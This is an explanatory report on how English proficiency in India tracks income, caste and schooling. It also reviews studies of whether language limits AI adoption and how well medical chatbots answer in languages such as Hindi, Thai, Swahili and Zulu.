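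Schooling makes the largest difference to English proficiency. Almost no Indian child learns English at home, and many of these adults left school before English lessons began. In 1986, 15% of Indian schools with grades one to five taught English as a first or second language, compared with 63% of schools with grades six to eight. Someone who left after fourth grade probably never had an English lesson.

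Socio-economic differences are larger for fluent English than for speaking any English. Graduates were about 1.6 times as likely as people with 10 to 14 years of schooling to speak at least a little English, but about six times as likely to be fluent. A tool that asks users to describe their symptoms in detail would therefore have more privileged users than one that answers simple factual questions.

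Azam and colleagues attribute most of the difference in English proficiency between men and women to schooling. The maximum share of women who could use an English-only chatbot about pregnancy would be lower than the national share of English speakers, and lower still in villages.

The table has no row for wealth. Newslaundry's *‘Income inequality’, ‘exclusive club’ and all the math* reports that in a Lok Foundation survey, 41% of rich Indians could speak English, compared with less than 2% of the poor. Newslaundry doesn't explain who counted as rich. If this is the 2019 survey in which about 6% of respondents spoke English, the rich made up at most about 15% of the sample.

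In 2022–24, 52.1% of the poorest fifth of Indian households had no internet access, compared with 11.4% of the richest fifth, according to NCAER. English speakers tend to be richer, so they are probably more likely than other Indians to be online, but many internet users speak no English.

### Who goes to school in English

The adults in the 2005 survey went to school decades ago. *English as a Medium of Instruction in Indian Education* (Borooah and Sabharwal, 2021) used two rounds of India's National Sample Survey to examine which children were in English-medium education, where teachers use English for most subjects. The share of primary pupils in English-medium schooling rose from 12% in 2008 to 23% in 2014. Pupils aged 6 to 10 in 2014 are now about 18 to 22, so these figures are a rough guide to which young adults had an early start in English.

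In 2014, 6% of primary pupils from poor households studied in English, compared with 26% of other pupils. Borooah and Sabharwal defined poor households as the bottom fifth by spending per person. The share of pupils studying in English was 14% in villages and 49% in cities, and ranged from 11% of scheduled-caste pupils to 43% of non-Muslim upper-caste pupils. Boys were only slightly more likely than girls to study in English.

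Scheduled-caste families are poorer and more rural on average, which explains part of the caste gap. When Borooah and Sabharwal held sex, poverty, state and location equal in a statistical model, the gap between the two groups shrank from 32 percentage points to 18. The model recorded only whether a household was poor, so it treated a family just above the poverty line the same as a very rich one, and some of the remaining 18 points may still reflect wealth.

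English-medium schooling does not guarantee good English. Azam and colleagues cite research on Puerto Rico, where a switch from English to Spanish as the language of instruction had no effect on how well people spoke English. Teachers at a nominally English-medium village school may not be fluent in English.

### How English and income reinforce each other

In India, schools teach English, English helps adults get better-paid work, and well-paid parents buy their children more and better schooling, so a family can keep this advantage for generations.

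Azam and colleagues compared the hourly wages of 32,445 men in paid work. With nothing else taken into account, fluent speakers earned nearly four times as much as men with no English, and men who spoke a little earned about twice as much. Much of that gap comes from other differences between the men, so the economists added controls, which let them compare men who are alike in other ways. The gap shrank as they did so (percentages converted from the logarithms in their results):

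| What the comparison holds equal | Fluent, compared with no English | A little, compared with no English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 294% more | 99% more |
| Age and social group | 232% more | 83% more |
| Also years of schooling | 83% more | 25% more |
| Also state, and city or village | 48% more | 15% more |
| Also exam results and repeated grades | 40% more | 13% more |
| Also district | 41% more | 14% more |

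Azam and colleagues give the final figures as 34% and 13%, treating differences in log wages as percentages. This common shortcut is accurate for small gaps but understates larger ones. They estimate that fluent English is worth about as much as finishing secondary school and half as much as a bachelor's degree.

English raises pay partly by opening up better jobs. When Azam and colleagues compared men in the same occupation, the wage premium for fluent English fell from 34% to 22%, so about a third of it comes from the kind of work that English speakers do. Language also affects which careers students can enter, because medicine and engineering are taught mostly in English. Borooah and Sabharwal found that in 2014, 28% of university students who studied in English were taking engineering and 5% medicine, against about 1% and 0.2% of those who studied in Hindi. These figures exaggerate the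 effect of earlier schooling, because students from Hindi-medium schools who enter engineering colleges are then counted as studying in English. Such students often struggle there. When the engineering institute at Roorkee failed 72 first-year students in 2015, one of them blamed having come from a Hindi-medium school.

How much English raises wages in India depends heavily on education. VoxEU's *English skills raise wages for some, not all, in India*, a summary by the same economists, reports a wage premium for fluent English of 40% for men aged 18 to 35 with a degree and 13% for those without one. Young men who hadn't finished secondary school gained nothing. For women, the average premium was 22% for fluent English and 10% for a little English. English therefore seems to raise wages most for people who are already well educated, which widens the gap between them and people with less schooling.

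English proficiency can improve marriage prospects as well as earnings. In *English Language Premium in a Marriage Market*, Miyamoto and Bedi (2024) posted women's profiles on a matrimonial website in Delhi and varied whether the profiles mentioned strong English. Those that mentioned it received 20% more views and 38% more expressions of interest. If some of that interest came from richer families, English could raise a woman's household income even if she never takes a paid job.

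Parents with money can pay for English. Government schools had 55.9% of India's school pupils in 2025, according to the Ministry of Statistics & Programme Implementation's *Results of Comprehensive Modular Survey* (2025). Most pupils who study in English are in private schools that receive no state aid, and households spend nearly nine times as much per child in private schools as in government ones, according to Next IAS, a coaching company for civil-service exams. English appears to be a large part of what parents are paying for. Using 2011–12 data on children aged 8 to 11, Mishra found that English-medium teaching predicted private enrolment better than any other factor (India Human Development Survey Forum, *IHDS Research Digest June 2026*, 2026). He also found that girls, Muslims and children from the scheduled castes and tribes were under-represented in private schools.

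English-medium education does not always follow socio-economic status. NewsClick's *Does English-Medium Education Hold Key to Power & Wealth?*, an opinion article by a campaigner for English-medium schools, cites a caste survey by the state of Telangana. More than 75% of people in six upper castes had an English-medium education, and so did more than 75% of Christians from scheduled-caste backgrounds, who are worse off than the upper castes on several measures. The church may have helped these Christians get schooling that their families could not have afforded, which suggests that public money could do the same for others.

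### What the wage studies can and cannot rule out

The final comparison is between men in the same district with the same years of schooling, so the wage premium can't be due only to English speakers living in Mumbai or staying in school longer.

Ability is harder to control for. A clever child is likely to learn more English and to earn more later, even if English has no effect on pay. Azam and colleagues used results from the exam that pupils take at the end of tenth grade, but only 30% of adults had reached that grade. For the rest, they knew only whether someone had failed or repeated a grade. Adding these measures hardly changed the estimates, and neither did adding the father's schooling for men who headed households. They therefore think that unmeasured ability is unlikely to explain much of the wage premium for English. This is reasonable if the unmeasured advantages resemble the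 measured ones, but they may not, because a good English-medium school also gives pupils well-connected classmates, which none of the controls captures.

Causation can also run the other way, since a man can learn English by working in a hotel. Other errors make the premium look too small. People misjudge their own English, which usually shrinks the measured wage gap between speakers and non-speakers. Controlling for schooling also leaves out any wage gain that comes from English helping someone finish university. The true effect of fluent English could therefore be above or below 34%. Azam and colleagues wrote in the 2010 version of their paper that fluent English "increases" men's wages, but in the 2011 version they wrote more cautiously that wages are higher for men who speak it.

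Other research designs avoid some of these problems. In 1983 West Bengal took English out of its primary schools, so economists could compare people who started school before and after the change. In *English language premium* (2012), Chakraborty and Kapur estimate that wages were 29% higher on average for those who started before it. Azam and colleagues cite a study that found children stayed in school longer after the change. The extra schooling should have raised their pay, so the loss from missing English lessons may have been larger than the wage gap.

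The best evidence of causation comes from a randomised trial in Delhi. *Job Training, English Language Skills, and Employability* (Loyalka, Mistree and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,260 low-income people, some of whom got a free training course that concentrated on English. The course improved their English substantially, and hiring managers who interviewed them rated them as more employable and likely to earn more, though their actual earnings may have risen less than the managers estimated. The course also taught social skills, according to the trial's registration (Loyalka (2021), *Large-Scale Randomized Evaluation of a Training Program to Improve the Skills*). The researchers conclude that the gains came from English, but the trial randomised only who took the course, so it can't fully separate the effects of the two kinds of teaching.

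The trial suggests that poor people can gain from learning English as adults, which is more hopeful than the wage survey's result for young men with little schooling. But the people who signed up for a long course in Delhi were probably more motivated than average, and may also have had more schooling.

### Countries where the pattern differs

Where nearly everyone learns English, the gap in proficiency between rich and poor can't be as wide as in India. In a country where 90% of people speak English, as in the Netherlands, at least half of the poorest fifth must speak it, even if everyone without English belongs to that fifth. Poor children learn it at state schools, so their parents don't need to pay for private ones. Rich people may still speak it better. In Singapore, many young people now grow up with English as one of their mother tongues, according to The New World's *English is an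 Indian language*. The same article describes English in Pakistan, Ghana and Kenya as a language used "at least among the educated classes", which sounds closer to the Indian pattern.

Most people in the United States speak English from birth, and those who don't speak it well are a disadvantaged minority. KFF found that 13% of people in households with incomes below $40,000 had limited English proficiency (LEP) in 2024, compared with 7% in households with incomes of $90,000 or more. People with LEP were more likely than proficient people to have no health insurance (23% compared with 7%) and less likely to have private insurance (37% compared with 57%). KFF attributes the gap in private insurance to people with LEP having jobs that are less likely to provide it. Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, makes up for some of the difference.

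Limited English itself causes part of this disadvantage. Azam and colleagues describe a study by Bleakley and Chin of people who moved to the United States as children. Children who arrive young learn English more easily, so they could use age at arrival, together with country of origin, to separate the effect of language on wages from the effect of ability. The effect of English on wages was larger than a simple comparison suggested. People can also lose their insurance directly because of limited English. In Illinois, Medicaid enrollees with LEP were over five times as likely as proficient enrollees to be dropped from the programme, and 85% of those with LEP said they needed help reading the renewal notice.

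However, better English alone would probably not close the insurance gap, because much of it has other causes. LEP is much more common among noncitizen immigrants (59%) than among US-born citizens (2%), and US law restricts many immigrants' access to public insurance. Among people with LEP, 31% of Hispanic people were uninsured, compared with 7% of Asian people, the same rate as for English-proficient people overall.

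### Measuring the gradient with the concentration index

Health economists often summarise a socio-economic gradient with the concentration index, which measures how concentrated something is among the rich or the poor on a scale from −1 to 1. For English proficiency, the index is positive when proficiency is more common among the rich, negative when it is more common among the poor, and zero when it is equally common at every level of wealth.

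To calculate it, researchers sort the population from poorest to richest and give each group a rank between 0 and 1, which is the fraction of the population poorer than the group's middle member. They then use this formula:

concentration index = 2 × (average of share × rank) ÷ overall share − 1

Suppose a country has five wealth groups of equal size. The figures in this example are invented:

| Wealth group | Share who speak English | Rank | Share × rank |
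|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | 1% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second fifth | 2% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Middle fifth | 5% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Fourth fifth | 10% | 0.7 | 7.0 |
| Richest fifth | 32% | 0.9 | 28.8 |
| Average | 10% | 0.5 | 7.8 |

The index is 2 × 7.8 ÷ 10 − 1 = 0.56. If 10% of each group spoke English, the average in the last column would be 5 and the index would be zero. If every English speaker were in the richest fifth, the index would be 0.8, the highest possible value for five groups with an average of 10%. In the example, the richest fifth has 64% of the country's English speakers and the poorest two fifths have 6%.

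The index can mislead because it measures relative differences. If every share in the example doubled, the gap between the richest and poorest fifths would grow from 31 percentage points to 62, but the index would stay at 0.56. The result also depends on whether researchers count people who speak English or people who don't. For the same five groups, the index for not speaking English is only −0.06, which makes the gradient look slight. The same problem affects the American figures. LEP is nearly twice as common in the poorer households as in the richer ones, but the difference looks small when expressed as proficiency rates of 87% and 93%.

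One common correction multiplies the index by four times the overall share. In the example, this gives 0.22 for speaking English and −0.22 for not speaking it, so the size of the measured inequality is the same whichever is used. The corrected index also doubles when every share doubles. It is safer for comparing India with a country like the Netherlands, where so many people speak English that the ordinary index can't exceed 0.1.

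Borooah and Sabharwal's index of inequality in access to English-medium education has a similar problem. The index compares six caste and religious groups, and is zero when every group has the same share of its pupils studying in English. It fell 42% between 2008 and 2014, from 12.6 to 7.3. In relative terms this is good news, because the share of scheduled-caste primary pupils studying in English nearly doubled, from 6% to 11%. But the share of upper-caste pupils rose from 28% to 43%, so the gap between the two groups widened from 22 percentage points to 32. The gap in points is more informative for an English-only tool, because it shows how many more children per hundred in one group had the chance to learn the language the tool requires.

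## Whether language limits AI use apart from income and internet access

If English speakers are also richer, better educated and more often online, they might use AI more for those reasons alone. Translating a tool would then add few users, because most people without English would still lack the money, schooling or connection to use it. Internet access can't be the whole explanation, because *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025) estimates that 24% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT in April 2025, compared with 0.7% in low-income countries. But these groups of countries also differ in income, schooling and language, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language. All the research that tries to separate these causes concerns AI use in general, not health.

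### What controlling for income does

To control for income, researchers compare countries that are about equally rich and ask whether AI use still differs between them. Suppose there are 20 countries, ten where AI handles the main language badly and ten where it handles it well (the figures are invented):

| | AI use in poor countries | AI use in rich countries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI handles the main language badly | 8% (nine countries) | 28% (one country) | 10% |
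| AI handles the main language well | 10% (three countries) | 30% (seven countries) | 24% |

The averages differ by 14 percentage points, but at either income level the gap is only 2 points. The other 12 points arise because nine of the ten countries in the first row are poor. Regression, the usual statistical method, makes this kind of comparison for several traits at once.

A comparison of countries that controls for income and internet access can account only for factors that researchers have measured, so the effect of an unmeasured factor such as literacy can be mistaken for an effect of language. Some people stay offline because they find little to read in their own language, so controlling for internet access can also remove part of the real effect of language. The gap in AI use that remains after controls can therefore overstate or understate that effect.

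### Countries with low-resource languages

*AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) is the main study of this question. Its lead author, Amit Misra of Microsoft, also led the work on AI User Share. The study sorted languages into high-, mid- and low-resource groups, mostly by how much text exists online, and labelled 147 countries by their dominant language, which is a rough method for multilingual countries. Hindi, Bengali and Arabic count as mid-resource, so the low-resource group contains countries such as Ethiopia and Cambodia, while Bangladesh, Japan and Brazil are in the comparison group. The study tests whether AI use is lower where models have little text in the main language, but doesn't measure how many people speak English.

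In 2025, AI User Share, which Microsoft estimates from its own usage records, averaged 9.9% in the low-resource countries and 21.3% elsewhere. This gap of 11.4 points shrank to 2.1 after the researchers controlled for income per person, electricity, internet access and the age of the population, so those factors account for more than four-fifths of it.

The remaining gap is still about a fifth of AI use in the low-resource countries, and it may matter more than it seems because many people there are offline and couldn't use a chatbot in any language. If 30% of a population is online, a shortfall of 2.1 percentage points across the whole population is a shortfall of 7 points among people who are online.

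Misra and colleagues made the estimate in four ways:

| Method | Gap (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted regression (main estimate) | 2.1 | 0.4 to 3.8 |
| Weighting alone | 2.3 | 0.8 to 3.9 |
| Weighting combined with a separate regression | 1.7 | −0.1 to 3.5 |
| Ordinary regression | 1.9 | −0.01 to 3.8 |

Weighting counts a comparison country more heavily if it resembles the low-resource countries in characteristics such as income and internet access, so Norway counts for almost nothing. Few countries with better-supported languages are as poor as the low-resource countries, so the weighted comparison group carries only as much information as about 21 countries. Two of the four intervals include zero, so those two estimates are consistent with no gap. All four estimates point in the same direction, which is mildly reassuring, but they use the same data and would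 share any error in it.

The researchers conclude that language drives the gap independently of income and infrastructure. That conclusion is too strong, because they didn't control for schooling or literacy. Someone who can't read will not use a text chatbot, even if it writes her language well. They mention low literacy as a limitation, but only for countries with high-resource official languages.

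They also recommend better training data as "the only solution". They estimate that removing the language barrier entirely would raise AI use in these countries from about 10% to 12%, far below the 21% elsewhere. In a country with 50 million working-age people, that increase would still mean about a million more users.

A year of data was too little to show a trend. The gap changed by an estimated 0.08 points between 2024 and 2025, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.0, so it could have grown or shrunk by more than a point.

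### The language people type in

Daepp and Slaughter had records of what individual people wrote, which country averages don't provide. They sampled 54,841 users of Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot in 227 countries and territories between April and September 2024, including only people with at least five conversations and no more than 250 people from each country or territory. Software identified the language of each conversation. They then compared the share of users in each country who wrote mainly in English with estimates of how many people there know English.

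In Africa and in Asia and Oceania, more users wrote mainly in English than the population's knowledge of English would predict, while in Europe and the Americas fewer did.

The African and Asian pattern could have two causes. Suppose 20% of a country's people know English and 60% of its Copilot users write mainly in English. English speakers may have taken up the chatbot while most other people stayed away, which is selection. Or many users may prefer to write in Swahili but switch to English because the answers are better. Usage records would look the same in either case, but people who switch still have some access, unlike those who stay away.

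Switching to English can't fully explain the 60% figure in this example. If Copilot's users were a cross-section of the population, only 20% of them could write in English, even if everyone who knew English switched to it. For 60% to write in English, English speakers must be at least six times as likely as other people to use Copilot, unless the estimates of who knows English are too low. Daepp and Slaughter call those estimates noisy.

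English speakers in poor countries are more likely to own a computer, so they would be over-represented among Copilot users even if it worked equally well in every language. Their over-representation therefore doesn't prove that language keeps anyone out. Students may add to it. Schoolwork was the most common use in most countries and more common the poorer the country, and the researchers suggest that students may have been the first to adopt AI in poorer countries. Many African pupils get their homework in English, so they would type questions in English whatever language they prefer.

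The best evidence that people switch to English when AI works poorly in their own language comes from Europe. Many Europeans who know English still wrote to Copilot in their own language, presumably because it worked well enough. If Africans and Asians have similar preferences, some of those who write to AI in English would probably rather use their own language. Several people interviewed about using chatbots for mental health support described using English as a second choice.

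The researchers also compared how often each language was used with how well models scored in it on MMLU-ProX, a set of exam-style questions in many languages. The average score was 64.6% for the languages of Europe and the Americas, 58.1% for those of Asia and Oceania, and 41.3% for five African languages. Languages that scored below about 65% were rare in the conversations, and even Arabic appeared less than a hundredth as often as English. Among languages that scored above 65%, use rose with the score.

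This could mean that people return to their own language once a model handles it well. But the languages with high scores also tend to be spoken in richer countries with more computers, and the comparison doesn't control for income. Daepp and Slaughter call their study descriptive and make no causal claims.

### English-speaking countries

In the World Bank paper *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, Liu and Wang (2024) found that English-speaking countries made about 25% more visits to ChatGPT than otherwise similar countries. They used estimates of website visits between April 2023 and March 2024, and controlled for income, internet access, population and the share of young adults, then for broadband, the structure of the economy, literacy and digital skills.

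Liu and Wang also ran their ChatGPT regression on visits to Google, and found almost no difference between English-speaking and other countries. If English-speaking countries just used the web more, or were richer in some way the controls missed, they would probably visit Google more as well. The advantage therefore seems specific to ChatGPT. Liu and Wang suggest that the main reason is its mostly English training text, and they also mention early marketing in English and the many professions, such as programming, that work in English.

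The result is less certain than it looks. Liu and Wang report a link with English fluency, but they measure it with a yes-or-no label for English-speaking countries, which could count India as English-speaking and the Netherlands as not. Their 2,136 observations also come from only 178 countries, each counted once a month for a year. Because a country's label doesn't change from month to month, twelve observations add little information beyond the first, yet the published margins of error appear to treat them as separate evidence. In the worst case, where each month repeats the last, the true margins would be about 3.5 times as wide and the English effect would no longer be distinguishable from zero.

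The Philippines shows how hard it is to separate the effect of language from that of the economy. It is a lower-middle-income country, but in March 2024 it had the fourth-most ChatGPT visits in the world and more visits per internet user than New Zealand. Liu and Wang attribute this to its technology and outsourcing industries. Those industries serve foreign customers largely because Filipinos speak English, so a regression that controls for the country's industries also removes some of the effect of English.

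The more recent study, Fan and Nguyen's IMF working paper *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (2026), looks at who benefits from AI within each country. Fan and Nguyen used samples of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to estimate how much time the conversations saved in different occupations. They then ranked occupations by pay and calculated a concentration index for the time savings, where a value near 1 means that nearly all the savings go to the best-paid occupations. In February 2026 the index was 0.49 in the United States, 0.78 in Kenya and 0.84 in India.

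In the main sample of 86 countries, having English as an official language did not predict the total value of the time saved relative to the economy or the level of the index. It did predict a slightly faster spread of AI use to lower-paid work. The index fell by about 0.004 more per quarter in countries with official English, after controls for income, internet use and other factors. This difference is so small that it would take more than twenty years to close the index gap between India and the United States.

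Fan and Nguyen don't think people's fluency is the reason, since current models can converse in dozens of languages. They argue that countries with official English write their laws, school curricula and business documents in English, so models learn more about how those countries work. This is plausible and would matter for health, because a chatbot that wasn't trained on a country's treatment guidelines may give advice that doesn't fit that country's clinics. But the study doesn't test this explanation. Its figures cover only users of Claude's website, who may differ from users of other chatbots, and exclude China, where Anthropic doesn't operate.

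### AI use after the models improved

Models now handle many languages far better than they did when Daepp and Slaughter or Liu and Wang gathered their data. If language limits AI use, use should have risen fastest where models improved most in the local language. Daepp and Slaughter propose studying new models as a natural experiment of this kind.

Microsoft's figures provide a rough test of whether language limits AI use. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, scored 50% in Japanese and 70% in English on a standard set of exam questions. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 87% in Japanese and 85% in English on a harder set. Microsoft estimates that between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, the share of working-age people using AI grew by 34% in Japan, 36% in Thailand and 43% in South Korea, compared with 18% worldwide. It grew by 19% in the United States and 16% in the United Kingdom, where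 most people had good AI in their own language from the start.

The growth continued in the second quarter of 2026. IT之家 reports a rise from 37.1% to 40.6% in South Korea and from 22.5% to 24.7% in Japan. A high growth rate can reflect a low starting point. Thailand's 36% rise brought it only to 12.4%, and it reached 13.4% in the second quarter, according to the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์ (2026).

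South Korea is the most striking case, but the evidence is hard to interpret because several changes happened close together. On the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100. Microsoft writes that GPT-4o reached all users in April 2025, but in the same month ChatGPT's pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli went viral in Korea and brought in millions of first-time users. The government also reorganised its national AI committee in September and announced plans late in the year to expand science high schools that focus on AI. These figures don't show how many Koreans were drawn by the better Korean and how many by the pictures.

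AI use also grew quickly in some places where language is an unlikely cause. Russia, Belarus and El Salvador are among the fifteen economies where it grew fastest, but models have handled Russian and Spanish well for years. In Russia and Belarus, a better explanation is DeepSeek, a free Chinese chatbot that is available where American services face restrictions.

The gap in AI use between rich and poor countries has widened despite better multilingual models, from 9.8 points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 points in the second quarter of 2026. But use grew by about 26% in the Global North and 24% in the Global South, so the South has roughly kept pace from a lower base. Japanese is a high-resource language and Korean a mid-resource one, so their progress may be a poor guide to progress in Chichewa. In Cambodia, which Misra and colleagues label a low-resource country, AI use grew by 25%,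 somewhat faster than in the world as a whole. Language most likely does limit AI use, but by much less than income and internet access do.

### Evidence on health use

None of these studies measures how many people use AI for health. Website visits and AI User Share both combine use for every purpose. The closest measure is Daepp and Slaughter's category of personal care, which combines health with fitness, sleep and grooming. Together with household tasks, it was the main use for fewer than 10% of users. It was more common in richer countries, but they didn't break it down by language.

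Language may limit the use of AI for health more than AI use in general, since describing a pain in English is harder than doing homework in the language of the textbook. But someone who can't reach a doctor may put up with a clumsy answer that a student would give up on.

Companies such as Microsoft could help settle this by publishing how many health questions they receive in each language before and after they release a new model. If Bengali questions rose, steady numbers of English questions from Bangladesh would suggest new users, while a matching fall would suggest that existing users had switched back to Bengali.

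## Health tools that accept other languages but work less well in them

The large chatbots now accept questions in dozens of languages, so people who know no English can use them, but the answers may not be as good as the English ones. For example, a woman in Durban who asks in Zulu whether she can take ibuprofen while pregnant may get a fluent reply that leaves out the warning against taking it late in pregnancy. She would have to compare it with the English reply to notice the omission.

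To compare how well a model works in different languages, researchers need to ask it the same questions in each. *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge* (Chen, Wass and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, which averaged 86.0% in English, 83.7% in Spanish and 80.0% in Chinese. But each language had its own questions, so the Chinese ones may have been harder. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 showed no clear gap when given the same 100 questions in every language. However, on up to 7% of those questions a model was right in one language and wrong in another, mostly on safety and dosing, where mistakes do the most damage.

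### Why answers get worse

These tools work less well in other languages mainly because there is less text to train them on. English made up more than 92% of the training text for GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, according to *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026). A model that falls back on what it learned in English can misread a symptom described in another language, and the error can carry through the rest of its reasoning. *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical AI in nine languages, reports on the written reasoning of HuatuoGPT-o1, a specialised medical model. All 15 of its Chinese answers came with reasoning in Chinese. Only seven of its 15 Thai answers showed any reasoning, and that reasoning was always in English, even when the final answer was in Thai.

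Medical vocabulary also causes problems. A Thai clinician told the *HealMed* researchers that many technical terms have no authoritative Thai translation, so doctors keep the English word. A chatbot that translates every term into Thai can therefore confuse its users. Patients also have their own words for illnesses, and many Indians say they have "sugar" when they mean diabetes. Drugs differ between countries too. German doctors often prescribe the painkiller metamizole, which is not sold in the United States or Britain, so a model trained mostly on American and British patient leaflets has less information about its risks.

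Safety training may be weaker outside English. Companies pay people to rate a model's answers, and from these ratings the model learns to send someone with chest pain to hospital or to warn against a dangerous dose. If most of the rated conversations are in English, this training may not carry over fully to other languages. In *HealMed*, an AI grader gave low safety scores to 16.6% of Swahili answers and 22.5% of Zulu ones, averaged over ten models. These scores don't prove that safety training is the cause, because a model that misunderstands a question can also give unsafe advice. Excessive caution was rare. GPT-4o, an older model, refused 2% of the Zulu questions and none of the English ones, and GPT-5.4 refused no Zulu questions.

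Voice tools add another step where errors can occur. The software turns speech into text, the model answers the text, and the software may then read the answer aloud. If the software transcribes a dose of "fifteen" as "fifty", the model will give a sensible answer about the wrong dose. For many languages, developers have few recordings to train speech software on, and even fewer of sick or elderly speakers.

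Everyday writing also differs from textbook writing. Many Hindi speakers type Hindi in the Latin alphabet, so "I have a fever" becomes "mujhe bukhar hai" or "mujhe bukhaar hai", often with English words mixed in. The medical tests described below use typed questions in standard spelling, so they provide little evidence of how well models handle speech or this kind of writing.

### Early tests

In 2023 the gaps were large even between the world's biggest languages. Jin, Chandra and colleagues (2023), in *Better to Ask in English*, put 2,070 health questions to GPT-3.5 in four languages and compared the replies with answers from medical experts. Added up over their three sets of questions, the results were:

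| Language | Fuller and more appropriate than the expert's answer | Contradicted the expert's answer |
|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 0.5% |
| Spanish | 80% | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 77% | 3.2% |
| Hindi | 54% | 5.4% |

In a study by Jin and colleagues, GPT-3.5 contradicted the expert's answer ten times as often in Hindi as in English. However, the study also used GPT-3.5 to grade the answers, and a model that writes poor Hindi may also grade it poorly. Medical experts who checked a sample agreed with about 94% of its grades in English and 84% in Hindi, though only one expert checked the Hindi.

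Nejadgholi, Molamohammadi and Bakhtawar (2024), in *Social and Ethical Risks Posed by General-Purpose LLMs for Settling Newcomers*, asked GPT-3.5 in 32 languages which vaccines a newcomer's children should get. They counted how many of the 11 vaccines on the Canadian government's list appeared in each reply. The English reply included 91% of them, the Chinese 64%, the Arabic 45%, the Hindi 27% and the Thai 9%. The Tamil, Gujarati, Somali and Igbo replies named no vaccines in any of three attempts, and the Igbo one was about children's books and birth control.

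The results come from a single question, so the score for any one language is unreliable. Urdu scored between 61% and 80%, more than twice as high as Hindi, although speakers of the two languages can usually hold a conversation with each other. Nothing about the languages explains the gap. The four complete failures are better evidence because they recurred.

A newer model, GPT-4, did better in Spanish. Joshi, Ha and colleagues (2024), in *Ensuring Accuracy and Equity in Vaccination Information From ChatGPT and CDC*, asked it 16 common questions about childhood vaccines in English and Spanish. Both sets of answers were almost free of misinformation. The Spanish answers scored as easier to read, at about an eighth-grade level against thirteenth grade in English, although the two grades come from different formulas. Some of the Spanish read like a word-for-word translation.

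### European languages and Chinese

Several studies published in 2026 found small gaps or none in well-resourced languages, but all of them tested models from 2024 or 2025. Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche (2026), in *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, took the medication lists of 100 elderly German patients, asked four chatbots whether the doses suited each patient's kidneys, and scored the answers for accuracy, completeness and use of sources. Scores were up to 4.8% higher in English than in German, and Microsoft's Copilot had the same median in both. The choice of chatbot mattered much more: ChatGPT's median score in English was 76%, while Gemini's in German was 43%. They considered even the best scores too low for use in health care. In German, three of the four chatbots gave potentially more harmful answers as patients took more drugs. This link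 was weak, but it did not appear in English.

*Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues, 2026) compared five models in English and French. Two French physicians prepared 180 short patient descriptions in French, translated them into English, and scored the models' diagnoses and reasoning out of 18. Four models did better in English, by 0.37 to 0.91 points, or 2% to 5% of the scale. Because translation usually loses something, writing the descriptions in French first should have favoured French, which makes the English advantage more convincing. On the final diagnosis alone, only one model, Llama 3.1, was significantly worse in French. Most of the difference was in the reasoning, such as whether the model mentioned other possible illnesses.

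The fifth model, OpenAI's o3, did equally well in both languages. However, its median score was the full 18 points, so the test was too easy to reveal a small gap. The two physicians also often disagreed about o3's answers. Because o3 was the strongest model in the study and one of the two newest, its result suggests that the gap narrows as models improve. Later tests support this.

Language models probably now answer simple health questions about as well in Chinese as in English. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions*, tested 11 models from May 2025 on 150 yes-or-no questions, such as whether cranberries prevent urinary infections. The models were right 95.3% of the time in English and 93.8% in Chinese, a difference that could be due to chance. In Polish, which has far fewer speakers, four chatbots averaged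 93% on vaccine questions in *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models*, but the paper does not give an English score on the same questions.

### African languages and Thai

*HealMed* is the best guide to models released in 2026. It tested 14 models on 1,000 English items and on machine translations of them into eight languages, corrected by 23 physicians and other medical experts. The models' average accuracy on the multiple-choice and reasoning questions was 2 to 4 percentage points lower in German, Spanish and Portuguese than in English. It was about 6 points lower in Japanese, Chinese and Thai, 15 lower in Swahili and 29 lower in Zulu. The Thai result is encouraging because Thai has much less digital text than Japanese or Chinese.

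The averages conceal a wide range between models. These are the scores of nine models on one part of the test, 75 questions from medical exams:

| Model | English | Thai | Swahili | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 93% | 93% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 97% | 97% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99% | 88% | 89% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 85% | 91% | 75% |
| Qwen3 32B (with reasoning) | 89% | 93% | 71% | 36% |
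| Llama 3.3 70B | 85% | 81% | 69% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 72% | 59% | 43% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 72B (medical) | 89% | 87% | 55% | 45% |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 85% | 71% | 59% | 53% |

With 75 questions, a difference of three or four points means little, and GPT-5.4 is unlikely to be better at medical questions in Swahili than in English. The larger differences are real. The first four models in the table are proprietary, paid systems, and at least two of them do almost as well in Swahili as in English. But Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 89% in English and only 79% in Zulu across all six sets of multiple-choice and reasoning questions.

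Anyone can download the other five models, so a health ministry could use them while keeping patients' data on its own computers. They did much worse in Zulu, but the comparison is unfair because most date from 2024 or early 2025. Newer downloadable models may have narrowed the gap, as the companies' models did.

Writing an answer is harder than choosing one from a list. When ten models, eight of them downloadable, wrote free answers, an AI grader found problems with medical terms in 50% of the Swahili answers and 64% of the Zulu ones. The models slipped into another language in 31% of the Zulu answers. GPT-5.4 scored about 4.3 out of 5 in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, as well as it did in the other languages. However, no physician checked the AI grader's work in Swahili or Zulu, and in Japanese it gave answers much lower scores than physicians did.

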